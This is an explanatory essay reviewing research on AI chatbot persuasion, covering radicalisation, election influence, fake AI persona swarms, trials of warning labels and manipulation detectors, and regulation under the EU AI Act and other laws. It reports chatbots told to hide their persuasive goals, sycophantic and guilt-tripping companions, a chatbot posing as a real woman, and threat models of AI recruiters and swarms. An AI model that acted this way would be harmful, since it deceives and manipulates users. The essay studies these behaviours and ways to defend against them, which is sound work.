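Chatbots matter most in the middle two stages, where a companion could agree with someone's grievances or several bots could pass for a circle of friends. Kunst and colleagues expect the danger to be greatest for people who are isolated, feel unjustly treated, are unsure who they are, or want clear answers and a close group. They don't claim that AI radicalises people from nothing. They point out that a system designed to keep people engaged could exploit these needs even if nobody behind it has an ideology.

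The model is a theory assembled from earlier research, and it does not show how many people move from one stage to the next or how much AI changes that number. Jaswant Singh Chail, the intruder at Windsor Castle, fits it only loosely, because he had no extremist group around him. The model allows for AI "peers", so we could count his AI companion as the group. But if one chatbot can fill any role the model requires, it is hard to find a case that would count against the model.

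A group could also build a chatbot to recruit people. Jonathan Hall, Britain's reviewer of terrorism legislation, has warned of such a "terrorist chatbot". Allen (2025), in *You Talkin’ to Me?*, thinks an ordinary chatbot that mirrors a disturbed user's obsessions is a likelier danger in the near term. Allen knew of only two possible cases with a political side, those of Chail and a 17-year-old in France who allegedly used ChatGPT to prepare a jihadist attack and claims it helped to radicalise him. Yeo (2026), in *When AI Agents Recruit*, adds two teenagers whom Singapore detained in 2024, after they had talked extensively to chatbots and pledged allegiance to Islamic State. Yeo thinks chatbots amplified beliefs that such people already held.

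Yeo found no evidence that any organisation was using chatbots to radicalise people. Extremists have used AI to translate propaganda, present broadcasts with fake news anchors and produce hateful memes. The FBI director told the US Senate in 2025 that members of violent nihilistic communities were releasing chatbots to do their work faster, but Allen advises caution because no details were public. Gab's Arya, which encouraged hateful ideas in nearly every test conversation, comes closest to a purpose-built extremist chatbot. However, its users have to go to Gab to find it, and many of them presumably hold such views already.

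Yeo fears that AI agents will soon seek out recruits themselves, by finding vulnerable people, contacting them under false identities and keeping up a personal conversation with each. Human recruiters have long done this, but only with as many people as they had time for. A group using AI agents, like a fraudster, could succeed by persuading far fewer people than a political campaign needs. If each conversation cost an illustrative $0.50 and the group won over one person in 100,000, each recruit would cost $50,000, and one recruit can be enough for an attack.

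That makes a recruiting chatbot easy to miss in an experiment, but it might be easier to detect afterwards than a scam. Police search the phones and computers of people who carry out attacks, so a chatbot that had recruited several of them would probably have come up in court. There have been no such cases, which is fairly good evidence that these chatbots have not yet produced many attackers. Court cases would not reveal supporters who never break the law.

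## From individual beliefs to harm to society

A fraudster or an extremist recruiter can do great damage by persuading very few people, but harm to a whole society usually takes more than that. If a million people with insomnia bought the wrong supplement, they would all keep sleeping badly, but democracy would not be at risk. Anyone who argues that chatbots threaten society has to explain how changes in individual beliefs add up to harm on that scale.

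Researchers have suggested four ways that AI's influence on individual beliefs could harm society. Chatbots could swing elections or change policies. Millions of people could come to rely on a few systems that make the same mistakes or share the same biases. People could lose trust in every source, including reliable ones. And coordinated AI accounts could fake public agreement.

### How many votes could a chatbot change?

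Suppose a country has 10 million voters. A campaign gets 5 per cent of them to have a persuasive conversation with its chatbot, and 10 per cent of those change their view. That is 50,000 people, or 0.5 per cent of the electorate. If they all switched from one candidate to the other, they would close a gap of 100,000 votes, which could decide a close election.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested how realistic such a campaign would be. In the first experiment, people either discussed college fees for illegal immigrants with Claude or watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later. In a second experiment, on three issues, a newer Claude model was no more persuasive than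 real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds.

People have to agree to talk to a chatbot, whereas an advert can play before a video they want to watch. The Yale researchers advertised their chatbot on Meta and offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 (0.9 per cent) wrote the chatbot at least two messages. The table shows what happens to the 50,000 if every voter sees such an advert and we add one obstacle at a time. We invented the opposing chatbot's strength, but a campaign that does well with a chatbot can expect its rivals to get one.

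| Assumption | People whose view changes | Share of electorate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent talk to the chatbot, and 10 per cent of them change their view | 50,000 | 0.5 per cent |
| Only 0.9 per cent talk to it | 8,800 | 0.09 per cent |
| The effect also fades from 13 points to 5 by polling day | 3,400 | 0.03 per cent |
| An opposing chatbot also changes four-fifths as many minds the other way | 700 | 0.007 per cent |

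Even these 700 people might not vote differently, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that a chatbot's effect on opinions poorly predicted its effect on actions.

Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs between $48 and $74 per vote gained, compared with $100 for adverts, but their assumptions favour the chatbot. They assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its experimental effect in real life and that adverts would keep only 1 per cent, the lowest guess among the 12 experts they asked. The median expert expected adverts to keep 14 per cent, which would reduce their cost to about $7 per vote. However, the study used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have out-argued champion debaters.

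Political campaigns already spend huge sums to little effect. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites an analysis of 40 field experiments which found that contact from campaigns had an average effect of zero on Americans' choices in general elections. The paper argues that AI had little influence on the elections of 2024, despite predictions of a disaster, and that American campaigns mostly used it for tasks such as drafting emails. But 2024 was a weak test of chatbots, because only 5 per cent of people in a six-country survey that year said they had used generative AI to get the latest news.

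### An assistant that people already use

A chatbot that people already use doesn't have to recruit anyone, so it can sway as many voters with a much lower success rate. In a Pew survey, about half of American adults said they used chatbots (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). Suppose half of the 10 million voters use the same assistant, and its owner secretly tells it to favour one side. In an eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, a hidden campaign like this shifted support for a monthly payment by an estimated 1 percentage point. The same shift among 5 million users would be 50,000 people, as many as in the original calculation, which assumed a success rate ten times as high.

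The estimate is very uncertain because the experiment's margin of error runs from a backlash of 80,000 people to a gain of 185,000. Velez and colleagues also chose an issue on which they expected views to move easily, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election. Anthropic figures that they cite show that only about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still get 10,000 such requests daily.

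An owner who tried this would also risk getting caught. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the press soon reported it. A subtler instruction would be harder for any one user to notice, but Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders could still detect it by asking the chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers became more political.

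Opinions about policies may be easier to manipulate than opinions about candidates, because fewer people have firm views on policies. Companies may also care more about policies. An AI developer, for example, has an obvious stake in how governments respond to job losses from AI, but not in abortion law.

### Everyone making the same mistake

Chatbots can also mislead voters without anyone intending it. Simon and Altay describe a test in February 2024 in which five AI models often gave inaccurate answers about the US election. McQue reports that before the 2026 midterms, chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong and were recommending candidates. Simon and Altay argue, however, that friends and relatives also get things wrong and people generally cope.

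Voters who all ask the same chatbot can all be wrong together, which is unlikely when they ask different friends. Suppose 1,000 voters each ask a different friend a yes-or-no question about a candidate's record, and each friend has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If the friends' mistakes are independent, about 100 voters get the wrong answer and the majority is practically always right. If all 1,000 instead ask a chatbot that is also wrong 10 per cent of the time and gives everyone the same answer, they are all misinformed on about one question in ten. The average number of mistakes is the same, but a voter who checks a wrong answer with her neighbour will hear the same error.

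In practice, friends share some of their mistakes, chatbots vary their answers, and people still come across other information by accident. Developers can also have a chatbot give a fixed, checked answer to questions such as when polling day is. A shared source may even be an improvement, since a chatbot that is wrong 2 per cent of the time would misinform far fewer voters than friends who are wrong 10 per cent of the time.

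The danger is therefore greatest if chatbots replace better sources, or if their mistakes consistently help one side. When Simon and Altay wrote in 2025, nobody had shown that chatbots were replacing good journalism or narrowing the range of views that voters encountered. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people as they switched from news sites and search engines to chatbots, and measure what they read and believed.

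### Doubting everything

During the 2024 US campaign, a claim spread online that photographs of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris were fake. The Atlantic Council (2024), an American think tank, points out that thousands of people had seen the crowd and that journalists had taken their own photographs. Such doubts give dishonest people an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend. For instance, a politician caught on a recording can claim that AI made it.

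Society benefits when people trust unreliable sources less, but is harmed when they also discount accurate ones, as the sleepless customer would if a slight suspicion of chatbots made her ignore an honest one. Simon and Altay describe a similar effect in a small German experiment. People who had seen a deepfake rated all types of media as less credible, even after they learned that the video was fake. But they had seen only one short video, and the researchers didn't check whether their doubts lasted.

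Simon and Altay think people are more likely to become choosier about sources than to doubt everything. People judge a video partly by who published it, so they may turn to the outlets they already trust. Politicians also denied inconvenient evidence long before AI, and their supporters believed them.

This is fairly reassuring about news events, which we can check against other witnesses and footage, but less so about conversations with strangers online, who have no reputation to judge them by. Most of the evidence concerns fake images, so we know little about whether talking to persuasive chatbots makes people trust each other less.

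### Crowds of invented people

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026) that one operator could soon run thousands of AI personas. Older networks of fake accounts tended to post similar messages on a schedule, which helped platforms detect them. Each account in a swarm would have a lasting identity and memory. The accounts would pursue a shared goal but word their posts differently, adapt to people's reactions and work across several platforms with little human supervision.

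These accounts wouldn't need good arguments, because people form opinions partly from what others seem to think. Suppose someone thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and treats each stranger's endorsement as weak evidence that multiplies her odds by 1.2. After ten endorsements, her odds are about 6 to 1, a probability of 86 per cent. If one operator runs all ten accounts, they should count as one endorsement at most, which would take her only to 55 per cent. The accounts deceive her about how many people are speaking, even if everything they say about the subject is true.

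So far, this is a forecast. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) reports no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI personas that joined a Reddit forum's debates for months, but they were trying to win individual arguments, not to fake a consensus.

An earlier campaign run by people suggests that a swarm might struggle to find an audience. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts in 2016, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes the limits on what human staff can write and test. But a shortage of readers seems to have limited the operation at least as much as a shortage of writers, and AI mainly increases how much a campaign can write.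 A swarm would have to win readers by becoming part of existing communities. Schroeder and colleagues expect it to do so, but nobody has shown that this works on a large scale.

Swarms could do some kinds of harm without persuading anyone. Thousands of accounts could harass a journalist or an election official into leaving public life. Users who knew about swarms might also start dismissing real people as bots. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators might welcome being exposed, because it would spread distrust.

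### How much harm has anyone shown?

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that real-world use of AI for manipulation is "documented but not yet widespread". More than 100 experts guided the report, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation was common, or that it worked better than manipulation by people. AI companies had seen few signs that people widely shared the output of influence operations, and only about 1 per cent of content flagged as misleading on social media was classed as AI-generated.

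Bengio and colleagues give reasons why persuasion may be harder outside the laboratory. Getting a message in front of people often costs more than producing it. People have more to lose from a wrong belief in real life, and they hear from competing sources. The researchers think the risk could still rise sharply if developers train models to persuade and users come to depend on them, but it could also level off.

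These findings mostly concern content posted in public. A private conversation with a companion chatbot or a shop's chatbot wouldn't appear in a count of misleading posts. The report also used evidence from before December 2025, so it doesn't cover the experiments with real petitions or the exposure of the fake dating apps. Its conclusion still seems right for politics, because the state operations that OpenAI has exposed since then used ChatGPT mainly for office work.

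### Whether a society can act on what is true

Researchers also worry about harms that vote counts don't measure. Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020) set out the broader idea of epistemic security in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*. A society has epistemic security if it can reliably protect the ways its members produce, share, acquire and assess reliable information. Its members need such information to act together in a crisis, such as a pandemic.

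They describe four threats. First, adversaries can interfere with decisions more easily, and so can "blunderers", who spread falsehoods without meaning harm. Second, important messages may not reach everyone because there is so much information. Third, closed communities form quickly and reject whatever challenges them. Fourth, technology makes it harder to judge which sources to trust. A chatbot could plausibly contribute to all four, but it could also help, for example by explaining a public health warning in someone's own language.

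Small effects can matter more in a crisis than in an election. Suppose an outbreak will end only if 90 per cent of people get vaccinated, and 92 per cent intend to. A chatbot that dissuaded 3 per cent of the population from getting vaccinated would keep the outbreak going. Most elections aren't close enough for 3 per cent to change the result.

The idea of epistemic security is so broad that almost any problem with information counts as a threat to it. Seger and colleagues developed the idea in workshops on hypothetical crises, and a later project by Demos, a British think tank, also used invented scenarios. Such exercises can reveal weaknesses that nobody had thought of, but they can't measure how secure a country is or whether chatbots have made it less so.

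### Could persuasive AI fix ideologies in place?

*Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the GPT-3 era, considers longer-term effects. It observes that religions and political movements compete for followers, and that those which try hardest to spread and to keep their members tend to grow. At present they lose many members, partly because children don't simply copy their parents' beliefs. Persuasive AI tutors and companions could reduce those losses.

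If an ideology keeps 80 per cent of its followers' children in each generation, about 33 per cent of their descendants will still believe it after five generations. If AI raised that to 98 per cent, about 90 per cent would. Fear of manipulation would also give parents a new reason to keep their children away from other groups' chatbots. In the essay's scenarios, the result could be isolated groups that can't cooperate, or authoritarian governments that never lose power.

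Sycophantic chatbots could harm society without anyone planning it, by entrenching what people already believe. Even a developer who tried to make a chatbot truthful would have to decide what counts as true, and might build in the mistaken beliefs of the time.

The essay also expresses doubts, and rates the threat as perhaps a tenth as large as the risk from AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. It gives a 30 per cent chance that companions as influential as a charismatic partner would be possible well before AI capable of long-term planning, but calls such figures "very made-up numbers".

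In the experiments on conspiracy theories, chatbots weakened those beliefs about as well as they strengthened them. This suggests that persuasive AI would tend to fix an ideology in place only where somebody controls which chatbots people can talk to. A government could do this by banning every assistant except its own, and strict parents could do it on a smaller scale. Where people can choose freely, the worry is that they will choose chatbots that agree with them.

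### Novels, radio and television

People have feared new media many times before. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes eighteenth-century worries about "reading mania", which critics linked to immoral behaviour. In 1941, the American paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Later, an American task force named television violence as a major contributor to violence in society, although important earlier research had found that television did not make children more aggressive.

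Orben argues that these panics follow a cycle. The public becomes alarmed, politicians ask scientists for answers, and the scientists start almost from scratch because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and people start worrying about that instead. Orben objects that this cycle wastes research and delays useful policy. That criticism doesn't imply that every fear was groundless.

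Simon and Altay place the alarm about AI and elections in this tradition. The record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster, and the sceptics did doubt the predictions about 2024 in advance. But the record doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. A chatbot can answer a person's objections, which radio couldn't do, and under Mercier's explanation of why mass persuasion fails, a trusted source with good arguments could still change people's minds.

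Alarm about AI can also do harm. Simon and Altay warn that exaggerated fears about AI could reduce people's trust in democracy. Fewer people might have believed the false claim about Harris's crowd if it hadn't followed months of warnings about AI fakes.

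## Trials of protections and the limits of current law

The simplest way to protect chatbot users is to warn them, and lawmakers have mostly chosen a basic warning, a notice that the user is talking to an AI. The EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to give such a notice since August 2026. In several recent experiments, researchers compared these notices with fuller warnings, or tested software that interrupts the conversation when the chatbot does something suspicious. Some of these protections cut a chatbot's influence by half or more, but it is much less clear whether they also make people ignore good advice.

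### Telling people what the chatbot wants

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a version of GPT-5.6. Using instructions from the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, they directed the chatbot to persuade with facts and hide that it was trying to persuade. One group got no notice. Another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the conversation. The third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

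Opinions moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position with no notice, 13.1 points with the label and 6.3 points with the instructions. The label failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98 per cent of each group knew they had talked to an AI, and three in ten of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The sleepless customer also knows that the shop's chatbot is a machine, but reading what the seller told it would help her.

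People who read the instructions also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. That seems fair, since the campaign told its chatbot to hide its purpose. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that governments might want to use chatbots to inform people, and they too could lose goodwill by stating their purpose openly. A disclosure also depends on its writer's honesty. The shop could say that its assistant "helps you find the right product", so the researchers want such statements to be binding and open to audit.

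A more general warning may also work. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told Americans that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 people, warnings reduced the movement towards the chatbot's position by 48 per cent. Also telling some people in the second experiment which side the chatbot would take made no clear difference. A school or a web browser could give the general warning without the seller's cooperation.

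The warning reduced the shift in people's views by only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because the chatbots hadn't moved people very far. But 48 per cent may understate how much of the persuasion the warning removed. The chatbots mostly argued against people's starting views, so part of the shift was probably the usual drift towards the middle of the scale, which a warning can't prevent.

### More discerning, or only more distrustful?

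Orchinik and Rand found that warning people did not clearly lower their general trust in AI, which they take as a sign that the warning was at least somewhat targeted. But every chatbot in their experiments was trying to persuade, so we don't know whether warned people would also discount a balanced one. Even slight suspicion should make people discount true facts from an honest chatbot. Researchers could test this by giving the same warning to people who then talk to an honest chatbot, and measuring whether they learn less from it than unwarned people do.

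Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, came closer to testing this, because one of their chatbots asked for donations to a good cause. Their tutorial has people act as a language model in training by predicting the next word, imitating example answers, and choosing between replies to earn a reward. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then talked to one of three chatbots. The first asked for donations to Save the Children, the second tried to get money for no particular cause, and the third recommended "featured" hotels.

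The tutorial lowered people's odds of doing what the chatbot wanted by 42 per cent. The chatbot's success rate fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal, so the tutorial seems to have made people harder to persuade in general. Fan and colleagues interpret the amounts people paid as evidence of some discernment. Among people who paid, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). But each group had only about 45 people, not all of whom paid, and those who still paid after the tutorial may have been unusually generous or trusting.

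### Warnings about flattery

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on 2,610 people who discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable. One group saw no banner above the chat, and the others each saw one of three banners. The first said only that the chatbot was AI. The second added that it might agree with them "even when you are wrong", and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and wellbeing.

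Again, telling people that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The two fuller warnings made people trust the chatbot less, think it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. The warnings made no clear difference to how far people thought they were in the right, or to whether they meant to apologise or otherwise mend things.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings may give a false sense of protection, because they change what people think of the chatbot without reducing its influence. The results support this less firmly than the paper's title suggests. The fuller warnings lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's sense of being in the right by 0.08 or 0.09. Only the first effect was statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size. Before the experiment, the researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect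 that would matter, and the results can't rule out an effect of that size on how right people felt. It would be safer to conclude that the warnings had little effect on either measure.

A warning about flattery may still work less well than one about political persuasion. Someone who learns that a chatbot is arguing one side of housing policy can try to think of the other side, but a user who asks about a quarrel and is warned that the chatbot may flatter her still has only her own account of it. And since the banner says that the chatbot "may" agree with people who are wrong, she can decide that it agreed with her because she was right.

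"Sponsored" labels have a similar weakness. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, more than half of the people who saw a label and a warning still chose a promoted book. When the researchers later explained what the chatbot had been doing, these people changed their minds about keeping their book roughly as often as those who had seen no label. If the labels had already made people take the sales talk into account, the explanation should have changed fewer of their minds.

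### Interrupting the conversation

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) describes DISARM, an interface that marks suspect replies as they appear, which a warning given beforehand can't do. In the paper's experiment, 488 Americans asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. After the third reply, about half saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each suspect reply classified the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. They could click to see the relevant words highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the goal it might serve. DISARM would have tagged the shop chatbot's remark about the interview as "emotional".

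On a 100-point scale, people without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal, while those with it moved 3.3 points, or 78 per cent less.

This effect is larger than that of any of the warnings, but DISARM relied on information it wouldn't have outside the laboratory. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a private plan naming the tactic it would use, and DISARM took its tags from that plan, which no shop would hand over. When the researchers had a language model identify the tactics from the text instead, it agreed with two human readers hardly more often than chance, and the readers agreed only moderately with each other. So the experiment shows what an almost perfect detector, which nobody has, might achieve. Some participants may also have reported an unchanged opinion because the screen had told them they were being manipulated.

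Many people continued to cooperate with the chatbot after the notice. Smith and colleagues classified the 1,927 messages from people who had DISARM and found no resistance in 40 per cent of them. People questioned the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5 per cent of messages and argued with its advice about six times as often. People who cooperated more also moved further towards the chatbot's goal, though they may have been easier to persuade from the start. DISARM lowered people's opinion of the chatbot's ethics more than it lowered their intention to follow its advice.

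AI Watchdog, by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, analyses only the text of a chat. A cartoon dog beside the chat barks when a separate language model flags a possible dark pattern, such as flattery or favouritism towards a brand. The researchers chose a model that anyone can download so that a future version might run on the user's own computer and keep conversations private.

In the test, 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot that used a dark pattern at ten fixed points. At one of these points, the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. The table shows how often each group of 30 chose what the chatbot steered them toward.

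| Protection | Steered recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7 per cent |
| Briefing on dark patterns beforehand | 60.0 per cent |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of one | 59.3 per cent |
| Warning during the chat that people could dismiss | 53.7 per cent |
| Warning during the chat that required a written reply | 63.0 per cent |

Only the warning that people could dismiss worked clearly better than no protection. Half of the unprotected group chose the worse hotel, compared with 13 per cent of those who got this warning. The researchers had expected the warning that required a reply to work best because it would make people stop and think. It may have annoyed them instead. However, the groups were so small that the difference between the two warnings could easily be chance.

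The dog also barked at about four of the 18 replies that weren't meant to contain a dark pattern, so a user who rejected everything it barked at would lose some good advice. The tasks included some choices in which the chatbot wasn't steering users. Comparing those with the steered choices would show whether the dog made people reject advice mainly when the chatbot was steering them, or made them reject its advice in general.

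Participants could also flag any message they thought contained a dark pattern, but 80 per cent flagged none of the manipulative ones. The dismissable warning reduced compliance without increasing flags, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that noticing manipulation and resisting it are separate. The flags are weak evidence for this, since people have little reason to report a message they have just been warned about. The ratings participants gave afterwards are stronger evidence, because people who saw the warning rated dark patterns as no more present than the unprotected group did.

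Noticing doesn't guarantee resistance, as the shoppers who saw "Sponsored" labels showed, and people may resist without being able to say what they noticed. A prompt to look again just before choosing may help users more than a lesson in the names of tactics, but so far the evidence for this comes from one small experiment.

### What the EU's ban covers

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans some manipulative AI. *Prohibited practices*, by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists four conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply.

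First, someone must place an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. This covers both the company that makes a chatbot and the shop that installs it.

Second, the system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Subliminal techniques work below the level of awareness, like an image shown too briefly to see. The Commission first proposed to ban only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament had the other two kinds added.

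Third, the techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. Under the Act, this means appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have. Because the effect is enough, the ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate anyone, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. If a shop's chatbot learned by trial and error that talking about interviews sells pills, the shop couldn't excuse itself by saying that nobody chose the tactic.

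Fourth, the distortion must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. According to EPR, a European network of disability services, the Commission's guidance counts physical, psychological, financial and economic harm.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that use any technique to exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again if they materially distort behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Xu and colleagues criticise this kind of list. It covers children but not a tired adult with an interview in the morning, and it is doubtful whether loneliness counts as a "social situation".

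The table applies Article 5(1)(a) to three cases. The answers are a reading of the text and not rulings by any authority.

| Case | Manipulative or deceptive technique? | Distorted behaviour? | Significant harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping chatbot with a hidden sponsor | Yes, if it conceals why it recommends the product | Probably | Rarely |
| Companion that pleads with users to stay | Probably | Doubtful for a single goodbye | Possible, but hard to prove |
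| Scammer's chatbot | Yes | Yes | Usually |

The Act mostly doesn't cover the hidden sponsor because it requires a harmful outcome. The wrong done to the customer's reasoning, which Akbulut and colleagues call process harm, isn't enough. The harm must also be significant, and a groggy morning or a slightly worse e-book hardly is. The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices fits better. It covers traders who hide their commercial intent or leave out important information, if this is likely to change what an average consumer decides to buy. It doesn't require significant harm, and it continues to apply alongside the AI Act.

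With the companion, small harms are hard to add up. A single plea may take only a minute or so of a user's time. Months of pleas might isolate a teenager or make her lose sleep, but a regulator would have to show that such harm was likely. Her age would at least bring her under Article 5(1)(b).

Scammers are the hardest group for the law to reach, although their conduct is the easiest to condemn. They can't claim the exemption for personal use, according to the European Commission's February 2025 *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. But fraud was already illegal, and a gang that runs a compound in Myanmar is unlikely to be deterred by an EU or German fine.

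The Act matters more to the company whose model the gang uses. Under the guidelines, providers of general-purpose chatbots should build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation, forbid it in their terms of use, and act when they learn of misuse. Free and open-source systems aren't exempt from the ban. But a developer can't recall a model that a gang has already downloaded, and Francis and colleagues found that medium-sized open models were good enough for romance scams.

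Breaking the ban can cost a company €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission says authorities should interpret the ban narrowly because the fines are so high. Anyone can complain to the authority in their country. But in February 2026, a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under it. Member states had also divided enforcement among many bodies.

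### The EU's code of practice

In July 2025, the EU also published a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models. For the most capable models, it lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must assess, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers who sign agree to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, test their models against that limit, and reduce the risk if a model exceeds it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

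The code addresses manipulation that targets large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. A developer could follow it fully without considering one shop's instructions about a sleeping pill. The code might apply if the same hidden instructions affected millions of users of a general assistant.

### Britain, the United States and China

Dukić and colleagues reported in July 2026 that standalone chatbots often fell outside Britain's online safety law. Parliament wrote the law mainly for search engines and services where users see each other's posts, so it doesn't fit private conversations with a chatbot well. The researchers want the government to close this gap and regulators to consider harm that builds up over a conversation, since each reply may look harmless on its own. They also want stricter duties for any product that works like a companion, whatever its maker calls it.

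Hidden sponsorship is again mainly a matter for consumer law. A 2024 British act bans misleading omissions and aggressive selling, and the competition regulator can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its global turnover without going to court first. Guilt-tripping by a companion chatbot might count as aggressive selling if it kept a user paying for a subscription, but this is less certain if it only kept the user talking.

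American states have focused on AI companions. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to say that a companion is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that they aren't talking to a person. People injured by a violation can sue. Before passing the law, legislators removed a restriction on unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a companion. New York has required similar reminders for users of all ages since November 2025, and a later bill there would ban companion features considered unsafe for minors.

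These reminders resemble the notices that failed in the experiments, where nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. They may be more useful to someone like Thongbue Wongbandue, who set off to meet a chatbot that had told him it was a real woman. None of the experiments recruited people who mistook a chatbot for a person. A reminder to take a break differs because it interrupts the conversation, as the Watchdog does.

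At the national level, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, it must show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choice, but it doesn't have to show significant harm. That standard fits well when a chatbot has a hidden sponsor. In September 2025 the commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from them, with particular attention to children. The orders didn't accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

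China's internet regulator has most directly addressed companions that plead with users to stay. Its draft rules, published in December 2025, would bar human-like AI services from manipulating users' emotions, and would require companions to provide an easy way to exit and not obstruct users who want to leave. They would also require a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a guardian's consent before a minor uses a companion for emotional support. The rule against obstructing users who want to leave is relatively easy to check, because an inspector can say goodbye to a companion a few hundred times and read the replies, much as De Freitas and colleagues did.

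### What developers have committed to

Developers can change the chatbot instead of asking users to resist it. For example, telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. The leading companies have also published frameworks listing which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them, though two of the largest companies differ in how they treat manipulation.

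Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. A model reaches the critical level if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale. Experiments like those of Akbulut and colleagues can help show how close a model is, because they measure what people do as well as what the chatbot writes. But the researchers paid people for a single conversation, and using those results to predict severe harm across a society takes a good deal of guesswork.

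OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks in April 2025. Its first framework, from 2023, had tracked persuasion as one of four main dangers, and the company had developed a test in which a model tries to talk someone into handing over money. Fan and colleagues later used that test for their chatbot with no cause. OpenAI said it would instead address the risk through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

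There is a reasonable case for this, since the harm from persuasion depends heavily on who uses a model and for what, which a test before release can't reveal. OpenAI's investigations have exposed several state influence operations. But investigators can act only on what they can see, and an instruction telling a model to push one supplement looks much like the instructions any other shop gives its sales assistant.
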